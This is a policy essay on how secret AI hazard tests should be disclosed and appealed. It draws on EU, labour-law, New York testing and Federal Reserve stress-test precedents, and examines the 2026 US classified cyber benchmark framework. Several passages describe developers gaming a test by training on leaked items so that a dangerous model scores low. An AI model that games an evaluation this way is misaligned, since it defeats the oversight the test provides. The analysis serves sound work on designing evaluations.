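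In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four standards on toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money*, the Court reasoned that standards form part of EU law once legislation incorporates them, and that people should have free access to them.

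CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) says the standards remain under copyright after the ruling. The case covered only four standards, although BEAMA's *European Court of Justice Judgment on Free Standards* (2024) expects the same reasoning to apply to every harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal.

If a law presumed that a model was safe once it passed a hazard test, developers could use this ruling to demand the test's specification. Their claim to the test items would be weaker, because knowing the items can undermine the test in a way that knowing a procedure does not. For example, one of the four standards describes how to simulate wear on a coated object before measuring how much nickel it releases. A manufacturer that knows this procedure still has to make an object that releases little nickel, but a developer that knows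 the test items can change its model's score without making the model any less dangerous.

The Court was also applying an exception for commercial interests, which does not apply when the public interest in disclosure outweighs them. The same EU regulation has an exception for public security that applies however strong the public interest in disclosure is. Items about dangerous viruses would probably fall under the public security exception, but the yeast item would not.

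### A union's demand for aptitude tests

The US Supreme Court considered a dispute over secret test questions in 1979. The Detroit Edison power company had invited employees to apply for six jobs at its Monroe plant. All ten applicants from the plant's bargaining unit failed to get an "acceptable" score on the company's aptitude tests, and people from outside the unit got the jobs. The union filed a grievance and demanded the questions, the answer sheets and the scores.

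The union accepted the company's right to use tests but said it could not check their fairness without reading them, according to the appeals court decision in vLex's *N.L.R.B. v. Detroit Edison Co*. The company offered sample questions and studies of how well the tests predicted job performance, and was willing to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labor law, ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, which had to return them without making copies.

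In *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board had overstepped by ordering an employer to deliver its tests and answer sheets directly to a union. A union's need for information does not automatically outweigh an employer's interest in keeping a test usable, and the Board's conditions gave too little protection against leaks. The Sixth Circuit then refused to enforce that order in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*.

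This gives limited support to review by a sworn expert. The case concerned an employer's duty to bargain, not a government's power to restrict a product, and nobody seriously disputed that the tests predicted job performance. At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing, the company's lawyer agreed that a "very suspect" test should go to a psychologist of the union's choice. A new hazard test, with no record of predicting real harm, is closer to "very suspect" than Detroit Edison's tests were.

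Employees who took the test also had the right to go through the questions and answers with the company's psychologists if they asked, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. Giving a developer the same right would be unsafe, because the developer could record the questions and train its next model on them.

### New York's disclosure law

A 1979 New York law made admission tests public after use. Organizations that ran the tests had to file the questions, answer keys and scoring rules with the state after reporting the scores. Candidates could ask for the questions, the correct answers and a copy of their own answers.

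Disclosure soon proved useful outside New York too. In 1980, students taking the PSAT, a national test, had to work out how many faces remain exposed when two particular pyramids are joined. ETS, the test's maker, had marked seven as correct. After ETS released the answers, Daniel Lowen, a Florida student, showed that the right number was five, because some faces line up to form a single surface. ETS raised about 240,000 scores.

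The main legal challenge to New York's test disclosure law was about copyright, not fairness to candidates. The Association of American Medical Colleges argued that the law would force it to disclose medical school admission test questions that it wanted to reuse. A federal trial court agreed in 1990. In *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991), an appeals court overturned that judgment because the facts were still in dispute, including how much disclosure would harm the test. In *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995), a trial court temporarily limited how the law applied to several other tests. Neither decision settled how much disclosure a state can require.

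Large testing organizations can spread the cost of new questions over many fee-paying candidates, but a hazard test has only a handful of developers to share it. At the invented price of $1,000 per draft, replacing all 500 secret items after each round would cost about $770,000, and the custodian could never publish the dangerous ones. New York's approach therefore suits harmless items that the custodian was about to retire.

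### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The closest regulatory parallel is the annual stress test of large US banks. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and calculates how far each bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the result helps determine the capital a bank must hold. A bank whose main capital ratio would fall from 13% to 10%, and whose planned dividends for a year equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of the minimum.

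The recession scenario is like the questions in a hazard test, and the 21 component models that calculate the results are like the grading method. For years the Fed published only broad descriptions of these models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2016 that if the Fed fully disclosed the models, banks would take risks that the models measured poorly. In 2019 the Fed released some equations and showed how its models treated hypothetical loans, but it kept the rest secret.

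In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open the process further, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models produced volatile results. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models' equations and coefficients and invite comments each year on the scenarios and major model changes. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticized the old system for "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

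Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gives ten objections, several of which apply to hazard tests:

- Banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. If many choose the same assets, the whole financial system becomes more fragile.
- Banks will object to whatever raises their capital requirements and ignore errors in their favor, so comments will gradually weaken the test.
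- Public review will slow down improvements to the models.
- The Fed cannot take back the details if disclosure turns out to be a mistake.

Some early evidence supports the third objection. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the Fed used mostly the 2025 models for its 2026 test while it reviewed comments. The Fed also decided to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. In June, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but the results changed no bank's buffer, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

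*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026. Barr cast the only vote against. Buffers will depend on the average of two years' results. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging starts in 2028 so that it covers only models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. It is too early to measure how much banks will exploit the published models.

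Under its 2025 proposal, the Fed would test the balance sheets that banks held on September 30 and publish a draft scenario by October 15, so a bank could criticize the scenario but not rearrange its assets to suit it. Sealed deposits of AI models would protect a test in the same way, because a developer could dispute the items but not retrain the deposited model. The developer could still train its next model on those items, so a set disclosed in a dispute could not be reused to test later models.

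The proposal would also require the Fed to consult the public on any model change that could move any bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average ratio by at least 0.1. A hazard test's custodian could similarly consult developers before any grader change that would move a reference model's score by more than one point.

### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

Banks complained that even careful preparation could not protect them from an unexpected failure. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines when that problem outweighs the danger of gaming. In the paper's theory, a bank chooses between a safe and a risky asset. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. If the bank picks the risky asset and the estimate is too low, it fails the test, has to switch to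 the safe asset and pays a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

An example in Leitner and Williams's 2020 draft works as follows, with invented numbers. The safe asset always pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and *w* dollars in a crisis, which has a 40% probability. The bank's expected gain from choosing the risky asset is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4*w* − 1, or 0.2 + 0.4*w*, so it always prefers that asset. But a crisis also costs society $1 if the bank is short of cash. Society's expected gain is 0.4*w* − 0.2, which is positive only if *w* is more than 50 cents.

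Suppose the penalty for failing is 40 cents. The table compares a bad asset with a good one when the regulator's model is secret.

| | Bad asset, worth 20 cents in a crisis | Good asset, worth 60 cents in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Society's expected gain | −12 cents | +4 cents |
| Chance of passing a hard test | 30% | 45% |
| Bank's expected gain under the hard test | −20 cents | −2 cents |
| Chance of passing an easier test | 45% | 60% |
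| Bank's expected gain under the easier test | −9 cents | +10 cents |

If the regulator revealed its estimate, the bank would buy the bad asset whenever it knew it would pass. Secrecy prevents this, but under the hard test the bank also avoids the good asset. If the test were easier, the bank in this example would buy the good asset and still avoid the bad one. Leitner and Williams prove that complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. Partial disclosure can be better still, for example when banks are eager to take risks.

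The result can reverse when banks differ greatly and all face the same pass mark. A reckless bank that would lose only 5 cents by failing expects to gain 10 cents from the bad asset under the easier test, so it buys the asset. A test hard enough to stop this bank would deter the cautious bank from buying good assets. If the differences are large enough, complete disclosure is better than complete secrecy.

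A standardized hazard test also applies one threshold to very different companies. A small company might drop a useful biology assistant because failing the test would put it out of business, while a large one could take the risk. This is a good reason to publish the threshold, the criteria and half the items, so that a cautious developer can see whether its model would pass by a wide margin.

It is a weaker reason to publish the other half. In the theory, a bank can exploit the regulator's errors but cannot change the regulator's model estimate for a given asset. A developer who has the secret items can train a dangerous model to get a low score, so disclosure does more damage than the theory accounts for.

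### An appeal procedure

A bank has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider a capital requirement, but the Fed alone decides whether to hold a hearing. A developer contesting a hazard test needs firmer rights because it cannot look for mistakes itself. The appeal must also be quick, because the developer may replace the model within a few months. The deadlines below are suggestions, counted from the day of the notice.

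| Step | Deadline | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The custodian announces the failed hazard area and the test settings | Day 0 | That the model is over the threshold for laboratory troubleshooting |
| The developer appeals and gives its reasons | Day 15 | Nothing new |
| The custodian retests the model on 500 fresh items | Day 30 | Whether the combined result is over the threshold, and the items too if the test runs on the developer's servers |
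| A sworn expert checks the items and grades | Day 45 | How many errors of each general kind the expert found |
| An independent panel decides | Day 60 | The final verdict and reasons that do not describe any item |

The developer may want the notice to include a score for each laboratory technique. If the test covers 15 techniques, each score rests on about 33 items and has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Such scores would reveal which topics the test covered but give little evidence of whether the verdict was right. The test settings are more useful, because the developer may notice from them that the custodian used the wrong version of the model or a faulty prompt.

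After a retest, the custodian should combine the two results instead of replacing the first with the second. If a model can answer 62% of all possible items, letting the developer substitute a second score would raise the model's chance of scoring below the 60% threshold from 17% to 31%. Combining the results would raise it only to about 20%. Combining them also protects developers. A model that can answer 58% of items has a 19% chance of failing the first test, but only about a 7% chance of failing both that test and the combined one.

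The retest should run in an enclave if possible, so that the fresh items stay usable for that developer's next model. The custodian also has to equate the two sets before combining the results.

The developer should nominate several experts with no financial ties to it, and the panel should choose one to review the grading. The expert works on the custodian's premises, reads the items and the model's answers, and marks the answers without seeing the original grades. The review has to cover both wrong answers that were credited and right answers that were not. Suppose the expert finds that 15 of the 310 credited answers were wrong and 9 of the other 190 were right. The corrected score is 304, still over the threshold. Reporting only the wrongly credited answers would have reduced the score to 295 and cleared the model.

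The expert can report these totals without describing any item. However, the expert cannot discuss a particular answer with the developer, which often understands its model better than an outsider does. The expert could send the developer general written questions after the custodian has checked that they don't reveal an item.

An unreleased model should stay unreleased until the appeal is decided, especially if the developer plans to publish the model's weights. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the regulator could let a few vetted customers use it in the meantime. If the custodian misses a deadline, the developer should get its costs back and an immediate hearing, but not automatic permission to release the model, because that would reward developers for causing delays.

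The custodian should bear the burden of proof first, by showing that the test was sound. It would need to produce its published commitments, complete logs, measured grading errors and an account of how it set the threshold. In Veerpalu's case, the ski federation could not adequately explain how it had set its threshold. The developer should then have to show that something went wrong in its own case, but it should be able to rely on the expert's findings, since it cannot identify a faulty item it has never seen.

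The law should also specify how certain the panel must be. If nothing else is known about the model, a score of 310 out of 500 makes it roughly 82% likely that its true ability is above 60%. That is enough to justify restricting it on the balance of probabilities. Requiring 95% certainty would in effect raise the threshold to about 318 correct answers and let through a larger number of dangerous models. The lower standard is reasonable for a temporary delay, and a regulator could require more certainty for a permanent ban.

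Neither side should benefit from withholding evidence. If the custodian has lost the logs, the panel should set the result aside and order a new test. If the developer refuses to supply the version without refusal training, the panel should assume it would have scored above the threshold.

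## The classified United States benchmark for frontier models

A developer that disputes the US government's classified test of AI models cannot count on an appeal of this kind. President Trump established the test on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, which expressly creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to carry out two tasks.

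One task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning why.

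The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help the government choose them. These partners get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, notes that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days.

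Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The order does not specify where a model runs during the test. The agencies probably need it to run on government machines or in a specially secured part of the developer's premises, to keep classified questions off the developer's ordinary servers.

### From June to early November 2026

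On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control office gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but both models went offline worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in the nonprofit's later lawsuit. The office had never used export controls this way. It let an undisclosed group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. In the meantime, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its own new models to partners the government had vetted.

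The agencies finished the framework around August 1. Axios reported on August 3 that the White House did not intend to publish it. An unnamed official told Axios that the materials might be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day the White House went through the framework with selected companies.

Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people with knowledge of White House meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy's memorandum relays. They said that the framework covers closed-source models whose advanced abilities might endanger national security, but that it doesn't clearly define either part of that description. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company's employees have restricted access, and the system logs every use. Officials from several parts of the administration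 carry out the review.

If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order, whose benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A "risk to national security" could also include help with biological weapons. Developers that have not seen the framework can't tell which definition applies.

The framework also reportedly excludes open-source models, even though nobody can recall published weights. The test therefore isn't a common standard for all developers.

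Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that grew out of the same order. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

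By mid-September the government had sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House for the text in October.

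On October 30 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records it found under the narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* points out that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on the refusal letter and its index, found no court ruling on the government's grounds in either document.

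### What officials withheld beyond the benchmark

The order uses the word "classified" once, to describe the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy argues that the order therefore classifies nothing else, and the text supports this reading. The order keeps the test's content secret, but officials have also withheld most of the test's design and the rules for using it.

The index describes 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

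- **The framework.** This is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government claims that its release would harm national security, that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects it, and that it is privileged.
- **The legal basis.** The government cites a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld the draft as privileged.
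- **The trusted partners.** There are 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that name the partners the government had cleared. The government adds a claim of commercial confidentiality here, because it derived the names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence.

The national security exemption claimed for the framework covers only properly classified information, but the official had described the material to Axios as unclassified. Officials may have classified some of the text later, or the official may have been mistaken. Neither possibility explains why the government could not release a single sentence of the seven pages. The order already reveals the 30-day review, the role of trusted partners and the purpose of early access.

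### Which secrets protect something

The government warns in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The letter does not explain how, but the case is strong for the test items. A realistic test of advanced hacking relies on unfixed software flaws that attackers could use, and even a list of the targets could reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. Foreign developers could also use the items to train models to carry out attacks. Leaking classified items can bring criminal penalties, which a custodian's confidentiality contract cannot impose.

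People who want more openness accept much of the case for secrecy. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to allow more publication but calls the NSA's expertise critical and warns that foreign adversaries could steal AI technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that evaluators should not release details that could help someone launch a cyberattack. Protect Democracy did not request the test items.

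The same reasoning gives much less support to the other secrets. The table judges each part by what its secrecy protects.

| Part | Does the order classify it? | What secrecy protects | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items and answer keys | Yes | Unfixed flaws and methods of attack | Keep secret |
| Threshold | Unclear | Little, if officials describe it in general terms | Publish a description of the capability |
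| Verdict on each model | Unclear | A head start for defenders | Publish when the model goes on general release |
| Framework text | No | Details of how the government guards the models | Publish without those details |
| Participating developers | No | Little | Publish |
| Names of trusted partners | No | Customer lists, and partners that thieves might target | Publish numbers and sectors, and names later if the partners agree |
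| Criteria for choosing partners | No | Almost nothing | Publish |
| Legal basis | No | Frank legal advice | State the basis, keep the advice private |

A description of the threshold would be more useful than a bare score. If the threshold were the ability to break into a fully updated company network without human help, a developer could run its own tests and predict whether its model would be covered. Foreign governments would learn only that the United States considers such a model dangerous.

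The names of trusted partners are the hardest case. A bank with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for thieves, and naming it would help them. But this danger largely ends when everyone can use the model. Anthropic's two models were free of export controls by June 30, so that reason for secrecy no longer applies to anyone who received Mythos 5 early. Commercial confidentiality lasts longer, but it protects the partners' names, not the criteria for choosing them. Publishing the criteria would let a hospital find out whether it qualifies and let outsiders see whether political favor affects the choice.

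### Whether a hidden test can build trust

The Cato Institute objects that secrecy defeats the purpose of an outside evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. If nobody outside knows the criteria, the evaluators or the results, the public has to trust the White House and the companies. People may suspect that a company got approval through political connections. They may also suspect politics when the government blocks a model, as it did with Anthropic's. The Cato Institute concludes that having no framework is better than having one that raises more questions than it answers.

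That conclusion goes too far, because public trust is not the order's only aim. If a trusted partner uses early access to find and fix flaws in a hospital's computers, patients benefit even if they have never heard of the framework. But secrecy makes it easy to misunderstand what a review means. The Cato Institute asks how people will know that the approved models have no serious misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behavior that their developers did not intend. A cyber benchmark isn't designed to test for that. If the White House published the scope of the review, customers would be less likely to mistake an assessment of hacking ability for a general certificate of safety.

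One complaint in the LessWrong post is that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they may be unable to learn how the government judges their work. A company's few cleared employees could receive a classified explanation but could not discuss it with the engineers who would have to act on it.

### The testing center that stopped publishing

Published results from a government body could have offset some of this secrecy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had published results for several models. As Budd's letter notes, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026, and an earlier evaluation had reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

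On June 9 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes that report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November 8, confirms that the center has stopped publishing its research and says Congress began asking why in August. It does not independently confirm that officials ordered the stop, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. If the pause was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August.

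The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also becoming less independent of the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the National Cyber Director and the president's science policy director. Supporters of closer ties think they could bring more influence and money to the center, which has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings. The National Cyber Director also advises the NSA on the classified threshold, so the center could no longer provide a fully independent check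 on that threshold.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects to concentrating power in the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise needed to catch mistakes.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about this. It assigns "such a determination" to the director right after mentioning the threshold, but elsewhere it says only that developers can ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered. The unnamed sources say officials from several parts of the government conduct the review. But these officials all belong to the same administration, and none has an obvious reason to publicize a faulty test. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence,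 so it may have its own uses for an unreleased model with strong hacking skills.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These nonprofit institutions, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for government sponsors. They already have secure premises and specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in a federal program that authorizes cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

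The proposal would solve much of the problem without releasing any test items, because cleared assessors could check the tasks and grading as sworn reviewers would. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money. Assessors could do much of the work before any model arrives, so it need not use up the 30 days.

The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers, so they would be independent of developers but not of the department. A center that gets most of its income from the department may hesitate to report that the department's test is bad. The government could reduce this pressure by giving each center a fixed contract for several years and requiring it to publish an unclassified summary of what share of the items were faulty and whether the NSA corrected them. Without such a summary, the centers might improve the test but give the public little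 more reason to trust it.

### Whether the framework works as a licensing system

In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6.

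The order's disclaimer does not settle the question because it limits only what Section 3 authorizes. The government acted against Anthropic under separate export-control powers, which a developer has to take into account when considering whether to refuse a "voluntary" review. Further evidence comes from the partner records, which show that officials were clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the final framework. The government was therefore deciding who could use certain models before it had finished writing the rules for doing so.

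Some evidence supports the opposite view. The export controls lasted 18 days, the framework reportedly does not apply to open models, and no public record shows a developer being punished for refusing a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents the order as broadly continuing a voluntary approach. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, even criticizes the order for not making its structure mandatory, but she wrote a week before the action against Anthropic.

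The description "de facto licensing" clearly fits the events of June. Whether it fits the framework as it has worked since August depends on what happens to a developer that refuses, which the seven withheld pages might reveal. If refusal brings a penalty, developers are entitled to know the rule, though not to see the classified items. A start-up that the White House did not invite to its August meeting has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and it may never learn what threshold the government used.
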